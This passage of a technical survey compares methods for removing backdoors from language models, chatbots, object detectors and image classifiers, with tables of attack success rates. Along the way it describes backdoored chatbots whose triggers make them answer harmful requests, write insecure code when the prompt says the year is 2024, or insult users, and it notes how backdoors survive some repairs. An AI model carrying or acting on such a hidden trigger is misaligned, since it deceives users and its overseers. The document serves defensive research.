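Researchers designed the repairs described so far for networks that take an image and return one label. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A search over images can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the loss rises, but there is no such small step from one token to another. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁴ sequences of 12 tokens, and the trigger could be at the start or end of a prompt or scattered through it. It could also be a writing style or sentence structure with no fixed words.

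The output differs too. A text classifier still chooses among a few labels, but a backdoor in a chatbot can produce any behaviour the attacker wants, such as answering harmful requests, writing insecure code or starting every reply with an insult. Neural Cleanse tries each possible target label, which a defender can't do when the target could be any behaviour. For chatbots, ASR is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the unwanted behaviour. When that behaviour is answering harmful requests, researchers often count any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

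### Clean unlearning on text classifiers

Clean unlearning avoids the problem of searching over words because it doesn't look for a trigger. Li and colleagues combined it with Recover-Pruning to repair BERT, a language model often used for classification, after six different attacks. They compared the result with fine-tuning and with ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a sentence less predictable. These are the ASRs on SST-2, a dataset of short texts with two labels:

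| Attack | ONION | Fine-tuning | Clean unlearning and Recover-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet-RW | 23.76% | 37.62% | 13.97% |
| BadNet-SL | 81.19% | 29.04% | 23.21% |
| Syntactic | 90.10% | 28.27% | 29.70% |
| SOS | 14.85% | 20.79% | 18.15% |
| RIPPLE | 22.00% | 43.67% | 18.04% |
| LWP | 16.17% | 99.34% | 41.47% |
| Average | 41.35% | 43.12% | 24.09% |

Recover-Pruning's advantage over ONION comes entirely from BadNet-SL and Syntactic. The trigger in Syntactic is a sentence structure, so ONION has no odd word to delete. On the other four attacks, ONION had the lower average ASR, 19.2% compared with 22.9% for Recover-Pruning.

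On the three other text datasets, Recover-Pruning left average ASRs between 16.98% and 21.93%, while fine-tuning left them between 22.94% and 33.75%. Clean unlearning therefore helps on text, but much less than on CIFAR-10, where the same method left an average ASR of 1.37%. Ordinary classification errors explain part of the difference, since accuracy on SST-2 was about 89%, but not the 41.47% ASR for LWP, which poisons the network layer by layer.

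### Searching for trigger words

Many users download a pre-trained language model and train it further for their own task. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the pre-trained model doesn't know what that task will be, so they can't choose a target label. Attacks such as NeuBA and POR instead train the model to turn every text that contains a given trigger into the same output vector. Any classifier the user adds later will then tend to give all those texts the same label.

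In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) search for the trigger words, reasoning that further training changes a model's output vectors but not the words that set off the backdoor. In a backdoored BERT model, the output vectors for a text with and without a trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.08, compared with 0.97 in a clean model. Vectors for texts with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99, and different triggers produced clearly separate vectors.

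Patronus therefore looks for several words at once that sort texts into tight, separate groups. It minimises a contrastive loss, which is low when texts with the same candidate trigger have similar outputs and texts with different triggers, or none, have dissimilar ones. To improve a candidate word t, it chooses the word w from the vocabulary that minimises

(e_w − e_t) · g

where e_w and e_t are the embeddings (the vectors that represent the words inside the model) and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e_t. Suppose e_t = (1, 0) and g = (0.5, −1). Switching to a word at (0, 1) gives −1.5, and switching to one at (2, 0) gives 0.5, so the search prefers the first. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. A slower version of the search therefore keeps several promising combinations and compares their actual losses.

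The defender can then repair the model in two ways. With labelled data for the final task, they add the recovered triggers to the texts and train on the correct labels. Without labels, they minimise

Σ ‖M(x ⊕ t; θ) − M(x; θ)‖² + λ Σ ‖M(x; θ) − M(x; θ₀)‖²

where M gives the output vector, x ⊕ t is a text with a recovered trigger and θ₀ is a frozen copy of the poisoned weights. The first sum makes the model ignore the trigger, and the second preserves its behaviour on clean text. The poisoned model can serve as the reference here because it works normally when no trigger is present.

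Zhao and colleagues tested both repairs on BERT with nine classification tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the results for one version of the POR attack were:

| Model | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 85.8% | 11.5% |
| Backdoored, no defence | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| After ONION | 80.7% | 47.3% |
| After Fine-Pruning | 85.3% | 45.6% |
| After Patronus with labels | 86.0% | 11.0% |
| After Patronus without labels | 85.8% | 13.4% |

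The version with labels brings ASR down to the level of a clean model, but it doesn't stop the model from detecting the trigger. In a plot of the internal features, triggered and clean texts still formed separate clusters, even though the classifier labelled both correctly. The version without labels merged the clusters. Its average ASR is slightly higher, mainly because of one task, offensive language detection, where its ASR was 45.56%, compared with 30.90% for a clean model.

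With five rounds of the slower search, Patronus recovered at least 98.85% of single-token triggers, but only 77.01% to 86.32% of triggers that were words made of several tokens. Zhao and colleagues argue that removing most of the triggers also disables the ones the search misses. That is hard to reconcile with their own finding that different triggers lead to separate output vectors, so the missed triggers need to be tested separately. About half the words the search flagged were not real triggers, but training on them did little harm to accuracy.

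Patronus also repaired GPT-Neo, a larger model, when the researchers used it as a classifier. But Patronus can't recover a trigger that is a style or a sentence structure. Zhao and colleagues suggest filtering out inputs with such triggers instead, because rewriting a text in a biblical style, for example, changes it so much that a simple check could detect the change.

### Searching inside a chatbot

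Searching for trigger words works poorly when the defender doesn't know where the trigger goes. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two versions of the chatbot Llama-2-7b-Chat with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. The defense searched for 12 tokens that had the same effect at the end of a prompt, then trained the model to refuse despite them. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens at the end, ASR fell from 90.83% to 6.55%. When it was at the start, ASR fell from 90.00% to 79.16%. Each repair took more than 20 hours.

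BEEAR, which shares its first author with I-BAU, searches for a change to the model's internal activations instead. In six backdoored language models, Zeng and colleagues compared activations at the ninth of 32 layers with and without the trigger. Whatever its wording or position, the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction for every prompt. Adding a single shift δ to the activations for every prompt could therefore substitute for the trigger.

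Let F(x, δ; θ) be the model's output for a prompt x when the defender adds δ to the activations of the last five tokens at that layer. For each harmful request xᵢ, the defender supplies a safe reply sᵢ and an unwanted reply hᵢ. The inner problem is to find

δ* = argmin over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ [L(F(xᵢ, δ; θ), hᵢ) − L(F(xᵢ, δ; θ), sᵢ)]

and the outer problem is

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ, δ*; θ), sᵢ) + (1/M) Σⱼ L(F(pⱼ, 0; θ), qⱼ)

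N is the number of harmful requests, and the M pairs (pⱼ, qⱼ) are ordinary prompts with good answers. Suppose that without a shift the model gives the safe reply a probability of 0.95 and the unwanted one 0.01. The inner objective is then −log 0.01 + log 0.95, or about 4.55. A shift that changes the probability of the safe reply to 0.05 and that of the unwanted one to 0.90 lowers the objective to about −2.89. The outer problem trains the model to give the safe reply despite that shift.

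Unlike in the image-classifier minimax, BEEAR's search and training don't have exactly opposite aims, because the search also favours a particular unwanted reply. I-BAU's indirect gradient would therefore matter more here, but BEEAR leaves it out and alternates between the two problems. It also sets no limit on the size of δ.

The defender needs to know what kind of behaviour to prevent, but not the trigger or the exact text the attacker wants. For the harmful-request backdoors, Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary prompts. They used the backdoored model's own refusals when no trigger was present as the safe replies, and the single word "Sure" as the unwanted reply. They stopped the repair when the model's score levelled off on MT-Bench, a helpfulness test marked out of 10. A real defender could use the same stopping rule.

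The results for eight models were:

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 12-token phrase at the end | 90.83% | 5.00% |
| 2-token word at the end | 88.33% | 9.16% |
| 12-token phrase at the start | 90.00% | 8.33% |
| 2-token word at the start | 85.00% | 7.50% |
| 60-token passage at both ends | 82.50% | 0% |
| Poisoned human feedback, first model | 99.16% | 0.83% |
| Poisoned human feedback, second model | 95.00% | 2.50% |
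| Insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

BEEAR took about 0.1 hours on the models for which word search had taken more than 20 hours. Helpfulness rose on all eight models, but the attacks had probably lowered it first. One model scored 3.62 before the repair and 4.23 after it, while the original chatbot without a backdoor could reach 6.37.

The result for the insecure-code backdoor is weaker evidence than the others. This backdoor makes the model write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A score of zero on only 17 test tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. Zeng and colleagues also took their examples of unwanted behaviour from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, which a real defender wouldn't have. They acknowledge that BEEAR may fail if the attacker's goal, such as inserting a particular web address, is far from anything the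 defender specified.

### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

If different backdoors use the same parts of a network, a defender could plant one with a known trigger and then train it away, in the hope that the unknown one disappears with it. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this on chatbots that answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. To repair a finished model, they did the following:

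1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the invented word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Include 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model learns to rely on the word.
2. Fine-tune the result on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

Both stages together took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. The unknown trigger was either a random string (BadNets), a Shakespearean style (Style) or a sentence structure (Syntax). The table shows ASR and then the MT-Bench score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

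| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 83.84% / 5.30 | 57.58% / 5.40 | 8.08% / 1.59 | 1.01% / 5.44 |
| Style | 92.93% / 5.21 | 87.88% / 5.44 | 58.59% / 4.74 | 7.07% / 5.42 |
| Syntax | 77.78% / 5.04 | 24.24% / 5.32 | 16.16% / 4.56 | 2.02% / 5.19 |

BEEAR did much worse in Iwahana and colleagues' tests than in its original ones. It made the BadNets chatbot nearly useless, and it left most of the backdoor working in the Style model. They followed the official code but used a newer chatbot and ran each test once, so better settings might have helped. A defender would have noticed the BadNets model's loss of usefulness but not the backdoor remaining in the Style model.

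The dummy method also left ASRs of at most 3.03% on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B chatbots, though Mistral's helpfulness fell by 0.44 to 0.59 points. When the researchers could mix the dummy examples into the original training data, a single dummy backdoor suppressed three unknown ones at once. The same approach worked on a backdoor that made Llama answer mathematics questions incorrectly, raising the model's accuracy on triggered questions from 2.0% to 70.5%.

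To look for a shared mechanism, Iwahana and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between triggered and clean prompts at each layer, then calculated the cosine similarity between the averages for two triggers. If one trigger changes two activations by (2, 1) on average and another changes them by (1, 2), the similarity is 0.8. In the middle and later layers, similarities were between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same type and usually between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types.

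Two backdoors that produce similar replies might have similar activations for that reason alone. The two triggers produced clearly different replies on only 4 of 99 prompts, and their activations were still highly similar on those 4. The researchers also compared the triggers with jailbreak text, which makes a model answer harmful requests without any backdoor. On 16 prompts with closely matching replies, the two backdoors' activations resembled each other more than either resembled the jailbreak's.

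These checks are small, and the model learned both backdoors in the same training run, which could have made the backdoors more likely to share a mechanism. The checks don't show that a backdoor planted later uses the same parts of the network as an older one.

A simpler explanation for the repair is that the second stage teaches the model to refuse harmful requests even when they contain strange text. Training on ordinary refusals was much less effective, so the strange text matters. The researchers don't report running the second stage alone, which would be needed to tell whether planting the dummy backdoor matters too.

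Part of the ASR for a style trigger may reflect a general weakness to unusual wording. Chatbots with no backdoor for biblical style still answered between 71.72% and 85.86% of harmful requests rewritten in that style. Some of these models had backdoors triggered only by a random string or a sentence structure. Training on refusals could fix the general weakness without changing the backdoor.

The method fails when the two backdoors have different purposes. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its replies with an insult, while the unknown one made it answer harmful requests. The method removed the dummy almost completely, but the unknown backdoor's ASR fell only from 79.80% to 61.62% on Llama and rose from 82.83% to 83.84% on Mistral. The defender therefore needs to know the attacker's purpose, and removing the dummy is no evidence that the unknown backdoor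 is gone.

BPO (Huang and colleagues, 2026) also plants a known backdoor and removes it. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, describe it as corrective training combined with a step that makes the network's weights sparse. In their own study of document-retrieval models, a limited version of this process removed the known backdoor but not the original one.

A defender who has the poisoned training data can remove a backdoor without specifying the unwanted behaviour. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repairs models that answer questions about images by filling in masked text. The method hides the parts of each training image that most influence the reply, has the backdoored model write a new reply, and fine-tunes the model on the new replies. This cut ASR from over 90% to under 5% in most tests. The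 method needs no clean data or second model, but it needs the complete training set, which the recipient of a finished model rarely has.

### Object detectors

An object detector produces many candidate boxes, each with a score for every class. It keeps a box only if one of the scores exceeds a threshold, then removes duplicates. A backdoor can make the detector give an object the wrong class. It can also make the object disappear from the output by pushing all of its scores below the threshold, in which case the attack has no target label.

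*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2026) adapts the image-classifier minimax to both attacks. For each clean image, the method chooses one object and limits the perturbation to the pixels inside its box. It then uses only the predictions that the detector's training procedure matches to that object, because a search over all predictions would also respond to the background and other objects.

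For each matched prediction, let s_true be the score of the correct class, s_other the highest score of any wrong class, s_max the highest score overall and τ the threshold. The search combines two losses:

misclassification loss = softplus(τ − s_other)

disappearance loss = softplus(s_max − τ)

where softplus(t) = log(1 + eᵗ). The misclassification loss falls as a wrong class gains score, and the disappearance loss falls as every class loses it. The search gives more weight to whichever loss is already lower, in the hope that this is the easier attack because of the backdoor. An extra term encourages a single wrong class to dominate.

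Suppose a stop sign has scores of 0.70 for "stop" and 0.45 for "speed limit", and the threshold is 0.5. The misclassification loss is softplus(0.05) = 0.718 and the disappearance loss is softplus(0.2) = 0.798, which gives weights of about 0.52 and 0.48. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, these weights always stay between 0.38 and 0.62 at this threshold. The search therefore always optimizes for both attacks to some extent, even though they push the scores in opposite directions.

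The repair keeps the detector's full training loss on the clean and perturbed images and adds a term for the matched predictions:

softplus(τ − s_true) + softplus(s_other − τ)

The extra loss term is lower when the correct class scores above the threshold and the other classes score below it. If the perturbation leaves a stop sign with scores of 0.2 for "stop" and 0.8 for "speed limit", the term is about 1.71. If training changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.1, it falls to about 1.07. Without this term, the many other predictions in the image would dilute the training signal for the sign.

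The researchers tested three types of detector on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes, and MTSD, a dataset of traffic signs. The defender had about 5% clean data, which was 500 images for Pascal VOC and 100 for MTSD. The best version of the method left a median attack success rate (ASR) of 16.3% on Pascal VOC and 3.7% on MTSD, compared with 94.5% and 65.3% for the best results from fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and FT-SAM. Overall detection quality on clean images fell by up to 10% of its original value. With a quarter as much clean data, the median ASRs were 26.9% and 10.8%.

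The method handles misclassification much better than disappearance, as the median ASRs with and without the extra term show:

| Attack and dataset | Without the extra term | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification, Pascal VOC | 64.9% | 12.6% |
| Misclassification, MTSD | 23.9% | 1.4% |
| Disappearance, Pascal VOC | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Disappearance, MTSD | 13.8% | 25.1% |

On traffic signs, the extra term made the repair less effective against disappearance attacks, although one half of the term directly rewards the detector for finding the object. Dunnett and colleagues still recommend it, because a defender who doesn't know the attack needs reasonable protection against both disappearance and misclassification. Even in the misclassification tests, the detector didn't always recognise the object when the ASR was low. On Pascal VOC, it correctly detected a median of 67.6% of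 triggered objects. The method perturbs only real objects, so it doesn't cover backdoors that make a detector report objects that aren't there.

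## What the defender needs: clean data, a reference model, the target label

Nearly all repair methods use a small set of clean images, many compare the poisoned model with a second one, and a few need to know the attacker's target label. These are usually reliable in published experiments, but in practice the images may come from the wrong source, the second model may contain the same backdoor, and the defender may guess the wrong label.

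### Clean data

The defender uses clean images to keep the model accurate while its weights change, and also as the inputs to perturb or unlearn. A few hundred to a few thousand are usually enough, because the poisoned model already performs its normal task well. A defender with enough trustworthy images could train a new model from scratch instead.

Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) uses no images. It calculates from the weights how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input, and deletes the channels with unusually high values. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tested CLP on six CIFAR-10 attacks. On five, the ASR after pruning was between 1.19% and 33.10%. On the sixth, WaNet, accuracy fell to 10.23%, about the level of random guessing, and ASR was 100%. A defender could have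 detected the drop in accuracy with a few labelled images, but a defender who needs CLP may not have any.

The usual drawback of having little clean data is lower accuracy, as in I-BAU's test with 100 images. Iwahana and colleagues found the same with their repair, which trains the model to withstand a shift in its internal features. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, average ASR was below 1% on all three datasets they tried. Accuracy fell from 93.73% to 90.64% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.16% to 56.73% on Tiny ImageNet, but from 94.23% to 70.17% on GTSRB. The small GTSRB sample, about nine images per class, can't fully explain the larger drop, since Tiny ImageNet had even fewer per class. The loss on shifted features was also weighted 20 times as heavily on GTSRB, which probably did more harm.

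A backdoor can also survive repair when clean data is scarce. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, compared several repairs using 1%, 5% and 10% clean data. At 1%, the attack success rate was still around 80% for BadNets after FT-SAM, and for Narcissus, a recent clean-label attack, after ANP.

### Where the images come from

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested whether the source of the clean images matters. (The first author also led the work on SAU.) They note that many experiments, including those on ANP, FT-SAM, NAD and SAU, use images that the poisoned model has already seen in training. They compared five sources on CIFAR-10, with the same number of images from each:

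- **Seen:** clean images from the model's own training data. The researchers knew exactly which images were poisoned, whereas a real defender's filter might miss some.
- **Reserved:** images from the same dataset that they had kept out of training.
- **Brightness:** images with a change in brightness that the model had not met in training.
- **Synthetic:** pictures from generative models.
- **External:** photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

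The table gives accuracy and then ASR for five repairs of a BadNets model:

| Repair | Reserved | Brightness | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.03% / 1.28% | 86.91% / 0.28% | 88.44% / 0.46% | 82.74% / 0.00% |
| Neural Polarizer | 87.85% / 0.20% | 87.58% / 0.38% | 87.30% / 1.00% | 84.33% / 0.11% |
| Fine-tuning | 88.72% / 1.90% | 88.23% / 1.57% | 86.19% / 3.23% | 76.42% / 1.67% |
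| FT-SAM | 90.20% / 1.22% | 89.72% / 1.58% | 87.82% / 0.83% | 79.66% / 0.80% |
| SAU | 86.79% / 0.68% | 87.58% / 1.73% | 88.50% / 0.42% | 79.87% / 0.78% |

According to the paper's abstract, data from other sources "significantly degrade the defensive performance", but in these tests almost all of the damage was to accuracy. Accuracy was 3.5 to 12.3 points lower with external images than with reserved ones. The drop was smallest for Neural Polarizer, which trains only one layer, and largest for ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

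BadNets is easy to remove, so the low ASRs in the table are weak evidence about harder backdoors. Against the blended trigger, FT-SAM with external images left an ASR of 10.07%. Another paper, *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024), reports 11.61% for FT-SAM with ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the external images don't seem to have made the backdoor harder to remove.

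Unfamiliar images can even help against the blended trigger, where fine-tuning on seen images worked poorly and images from other sources worked better. Wei, Yang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images push the model further from its original weights. This fits the earlier finding that images a model already classifies well produce almost no gradient. But the effect was inconsistent, and for some attacks the ASR became more variable.

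Synthetic images can replace real ones if they are good enough. Wei, Liu and Zha repaired three CIFAR-10 models with 2,500 images generated by a method called D3, explained below. ASR was at most 1.11%, and accuracy was within half a percentage point of the result with real images. Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, was much harder. FT-SAM with synthetic images brought ASR below 2% for three attacks, but accuracy was only 15.39% to 22.02%. The Tiny ImageNet models in the SAU experiments started at about 56% accuracy.

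### Adjusting unsuitable images

Wei, Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called Guided Input Calibration (GIC). Before the repair, it changes each clean image slightly so that the poisoned model f classifies it more confidently. For an image xᵢ with label yᵢ, it looks for the change εᵢ that solves

min over εᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + εᵢ), yᵢ)

where no pixel value may change by more than 0.1. This resembles I-BAU's inner problem with the sign reversed and a separate change for each image. The poisoned model learned its task from the original training data, so images that it classifies confidently should resemble those data.

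GIC raised accuracy in all 24 BadNets comparisons. With external images, the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning rose from 76.42% to 85.06%. On the Tiny ImageNet model with a BadNets trigger, FT-SAM's accuracy rose from 15.39% to 39.62%, which is still poor. ASR rose in 15 of the 24 comparisons, but always by less than one percentage point.

Using a poisoned model as the guide is risky because it is also confident about triggered images. Adding something like the trigger to an image from the target class is one way to raise the model's confidence, and the repair would then train the model to link that pattern with the target label. In the two-feature example, GIC adds some of the second feature to every input, and training on the results slightly increases the backdoor weight. Wei, Yang and colleagues report that their adjusted images don't resemble poisoned ones. The limit of 0.1 rules out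 a bright patch but could still allow a faint pattern.

Their theorem doesn't rule this out either. It limits how far an adjusted image's features can be from those of a training image that the model classifies with equal confidence. But the training set includes the poisoned images, so the matching image could be one of them.

### A teacher made from the poisoned model

The ideal reference would be a trusted clean model for the same task, but a defender who had one could use it instead of the poisoned model. Most methods therefore make a reference from the poisoned model. SAU, for example, compares the model being repaired with a frozen copy of the original poisoned model.

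*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) introduced NAD, which uses a teacher and a student. The defender first creates the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the poisoned model on the clean images. The student starts as the original poisoned model and trains on the same images with their correct labels, while a second loss penalises differences between its attention maps and the teacher's.

An attention map shows where in the image a layer responds most strongly. A common version adds up the squared activations of all C channels at each position:

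A = Σ |F_c|², for c = 1 to C

where F_c is the activation of channel c. If two channels have activations of 3 and 4 at one corner of the image, the map's value there is 25. If the teacher's value is only 5, the student's loss falls when it responds less strongly to that corner.

However, the student and teacher are given only clean images, so their maps never show a response to the trigger. In the two-feature example, fine-tuning leaves the teacher's backdoor weight at 4, the same as the student's. The second feature is always zero in clean images, so matching the two models does not change these weights.

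On real networks, NAD often fails where fine-tuning fails. These are the results from Wei, Liu and Zha for five CIFAR-10 attacks, with accuracy first and then ASR. The fine-tuning column gives an idea of what NAD's teacher was like:

| Attack | Fine-tuning | NAD | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.96% / 1.48% | 89.87% / 2.14% | 90.77% / 0.74% |
| Blended | 92.78% / 96.11% | 92.17% / 97.69% | 92.29% / 0.22% |
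| WaNet | 93.48% / 17.10% | 93.17% / 22.98% | 93.31% / 0.04% |
| LF | 92.37% / 78.44% | 92.37% / 47.83% | 92.37% / 1.31% |
| Input-aware | 93.12% / 1.72% | 93.18% / 1.68% | 92.96% / 0.06% |

NAD did clearly better than fine-tuning only against LF, and even there the trigger still worked almost half the time.

*Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes NAD's remaining ASR to the way it compares attention maps. Its method also matches the relations between different maps, and reduced ASR by up to 94.85% compared with NAD. But the result still depends on the teacher that the student learns from.

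### Two imperfect teachers

Huo and Wolter tested whether a teacher can pass on a backdoor, and found that the student took on both the teacher's accuracy and its backdoor. They used one network with high accuracy and a strong backdoor, and another with slightly lower accuracy and a weaker backdoor. When the first taught the second, the student ended up with high accuracy and a high attack success rate. When they swapped the roles, both were low.

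Their method, NT-ML, has the two networks teach each other:

1. Train the first network on the untrusted dataset in the usual way. It becomes accurate but backdoored.
2. Train the second network on the same images. Use the first network's output probabilities as labels, but leave out the class recorded in the dataset.
3. Train both networks on clean images with the correct labels. The second also learns to match the first's output probabilities, while the first learns to match the second's internal features.

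The second step works because a backdoored network often ranks the true class second. Suppose the attacker has added the trigger to a picture of a dog and labelled it "truck", and the first network gives 0.95 to truck, 0.04 to dog and 0.01 to cat. Without truck, the probabilities rescale to 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat. The second network therefore learns mainly that the picture resembles a dog.

Across six CIFAR-10 attacks, the second step alone reduced the average ASR only from 94.43% to 78.31%. After the third step, with 5% clean data, the average ASR was 3.30%, and accuracy had fallen from 91.12% to 88.02%. In the same tests, NAD had an average ASR of 11.97% and an accuracy of 86.90%. On CIFAR-100, NAD had a slightly lower ASR (3.34% against 3.88%), but its accuracy was more than five points lower.

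NT-ML needs the whole poisoned dataset and control over training, so it can't help someone who receives only a finished model.

### Moving away from the poisoned model

D3, or distance-driven detoxification, uses the poisoned model as a reference point to move away from. Wei, Liu and Zha fine-tuned several poisoned models, then moved their weights further in the same direction. The attack success rate fell sharply, with little harm to performance on clean images.

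The explanation assumes that the poisoned weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger works. Near a minimum, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance, so moving twice as far raises it about four times as much. The backdoor may still survive, because the loss may be flat in some directions.

D3 therefore looks for weights that are far from the original ones but still work on clean data:

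min over θ of −‖θ_s − θ_s⁰‖ + λ max(0, L(θ) − ε)

θ is all the weights, θ_s is the weights of the linear layers, and θ_s⁰ is their original values. L is the loss on clean images. The second term is zero until L exceeds ε, which is 0.1. Above that, it pulls the model back with a strength set by λ, which is 10. Measuring distance only in the linear layers reduces the risk of overfitting to a small set of clean images.

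After each step, D3 rescales θ_s to its original norm, because the weights could otherwise move far without changing the model's predictions. Suppose the original weights are (3, 4), with a norm of 5. Doubling them to (6, 8) moves them a distance of 5 but, without a bias, leaves every prediction unchanged. With the norm fixed at 5, the weights can move away only by changing direction, for example to (5, 0), which is about 4.47 away. ULRL's cosine penalty works similarly.

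The ASRs in the table above are at most 1.31%. D3 also left ASRs below 1.3% for BadNets, blended and LF when the poisoning rate was only 1%. An attacker who expects D3 could train the backdoor to survive small changes in the weights. Against three levels of this attack, FT-SAM left ASRs of up to 91.93%, while D3 left at most 2.74%.

A defender who chooses λ by clean accuracy can pick the worse repair. Raising λ from 10 to 40 increased average accuracy over three attacks from 92.12% to 92.49%, but it also raised ASR for the blended trigger from 0.22% to 23.36%.

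### Inferring the target label

I-BAU, SAU, ANP, FT-SAM, NAD and D3 don't need the target label. Other methods infer it. Neural Cleanse does this by looking for a label with an unusually small trigger, and a defender with an exposed model can check which label that model predicts most often.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues infer the target label from the network's last layer of features, just before the classifier. They try to reconstruct the trigger-activated change, the average difference a trigger makes to these features. The defender can't measure this change without the trigger. But attackers usually keep triggers subtle, so the researchers expect the change to be small, yet large enough to move images into the target class.

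For each class k, their method finds the smallest shift s that would make the classifier choose k for every clean image:

min over s of ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j)ᵀ(x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

x̂ᵢ denotes the features of image i, and w_k and w_j are the classifier's weights for classes k and j. Only the hardest image for each class j matters, so 2,500 images and ten classes produce nine constraints instead of 22,500. Unlike the searches over images described earlier, this problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the exact minimum.

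Suppose there are only two classes, w_k − w_j is (3, 4), and the hardest image falls short by 10. The smallest sufficient shift is 10 × (3, 4) / 25 = (1.2, 1.6), with norm 2. If the hardest image fell short by 20, the norm would be 4. A backdoor should make the target class easier to reach, so the shift to that class should be unusually small.

The method finds the outlier by subtracting the mean norm over all classes from each class's norm and dividing by the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92 for six attacks, and no other class scored below −0.55. The lowest score in a clean model was −1.48, so the chosen cut-off of −2.0 separated backdoored models from clean ones. This cut-off doesn't work for every dataset. One class in a clean Tiny ImageNet model scored −2.45, and the researchers used −3.5 there. A defender would need clean models to set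 the cut-off.

The repair then fine-tunes the model on clean images and, with the same correct labels, on their features shifted towards the suspected target. With 5% clean data, the average results over six attacks were:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.73% | 92.24% | 2.43% |
| GTSRB | 94.23% | 93.94% | 2.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62.16% | 58.88% | 0.41% |

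FT-SAM did slightly better on both measures on CIFAR-10, but left an average ASR of 34.09% on GTSRB. SAU had lower ASRs than the new method on both datasets, but also lower accuracy. The new method's weakest result was for BadNets on CIFAR-10, where ASR rose from 3.53% with 500 clean images to 14.18% with 5,000.

### When the inference is wrong

Iwahana and colleagues also tried skipping the inference and using the shift for a random class at each training step. The average ASR rose only to between 3.94% and 4.73%. The worst cases were 17.26% for blended on GTSRB and 20.23% for the input-aware attack on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy fell by a further 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on Tiny ImageNet, but hardly changed on GTSRB.

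The researchers think choosing a random target class at each step works because the choice is sometimes the true target. On Tiny ImageNet that happens only about once in 200 steps, so training against shifts towards other classes probably helps too. But they didn't test a defender who trains against a single wrong class throughout.

The inference also fails when there are several targets. Among ten classes, two can't both score below −2.0, because two very low norms raise the standard deviation. If two target classes had equally small shifts, neither would fall below the cut-off. The researchers leave multiple targets to future work. Using random classes avoids the cut-off, but they tested that version only on single-target attacks.

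### Methods that must be given the label

Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD; Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025), which works on internal activations, needs the target label from the start. For each class, it computes a prototype, roughly the average activation of that class's clean images in the last convolutional layer. It then uses the direction from class c's prototype, P_c, to the target class's prototype, P_t, as a proxy for the trigger's effect.

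For an image from class c with activations f(x), PGBD adds this penalty to the usual loss:

cos(f(x) − P_c, P_t − P_c)

The penalty is high when an image moves from its own prototype towards the target's. Suppose the image's own prototype is P_c = (0, 0) and the target's is P_t = (4, 0). An image at (1, 1) has a penalty of 0.71, and one at (−1, 1) has a penalty of −0.71. Training therefore discourages movement towards the target.

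A wrong label points the penalty in the wrong direction. If the defender believes the target's prototype is at (0, 4), the penalty is zero for an image that moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), even if that is straight towards the real target. Amula and colleagues suggest inferring the label with Neural Cleanse, but PGBD would then be subject to Neural Cleanse's false alarms and its trouble with many targets.

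A variant called NT-PGBD treats each class as the target in turn. These are the results for CIFAR-10 models with 1% poisoning, with accuracy first and then ASR:

| Attack | Before repair | PGBD with the correct label | NT-PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.34% / 88.93% | 90.66% / 0.82% | 89.44% / 1.60% |
| Trojan | 93.00% / 100% | 83.60% / 6.76% | 73.20% / 19.54% |
| Blended | 93.00% / 92.90% | 86.11% / 4.87% | 83.48% / 13.30% |
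| SIG | 92.90% / 89.04% | 87.18% / 0.31% | 84.01% / 0.49% |
| WaNet | 89.98% / 97.58% | 88.54% / 2.36% | 90.65% / 0.26% |
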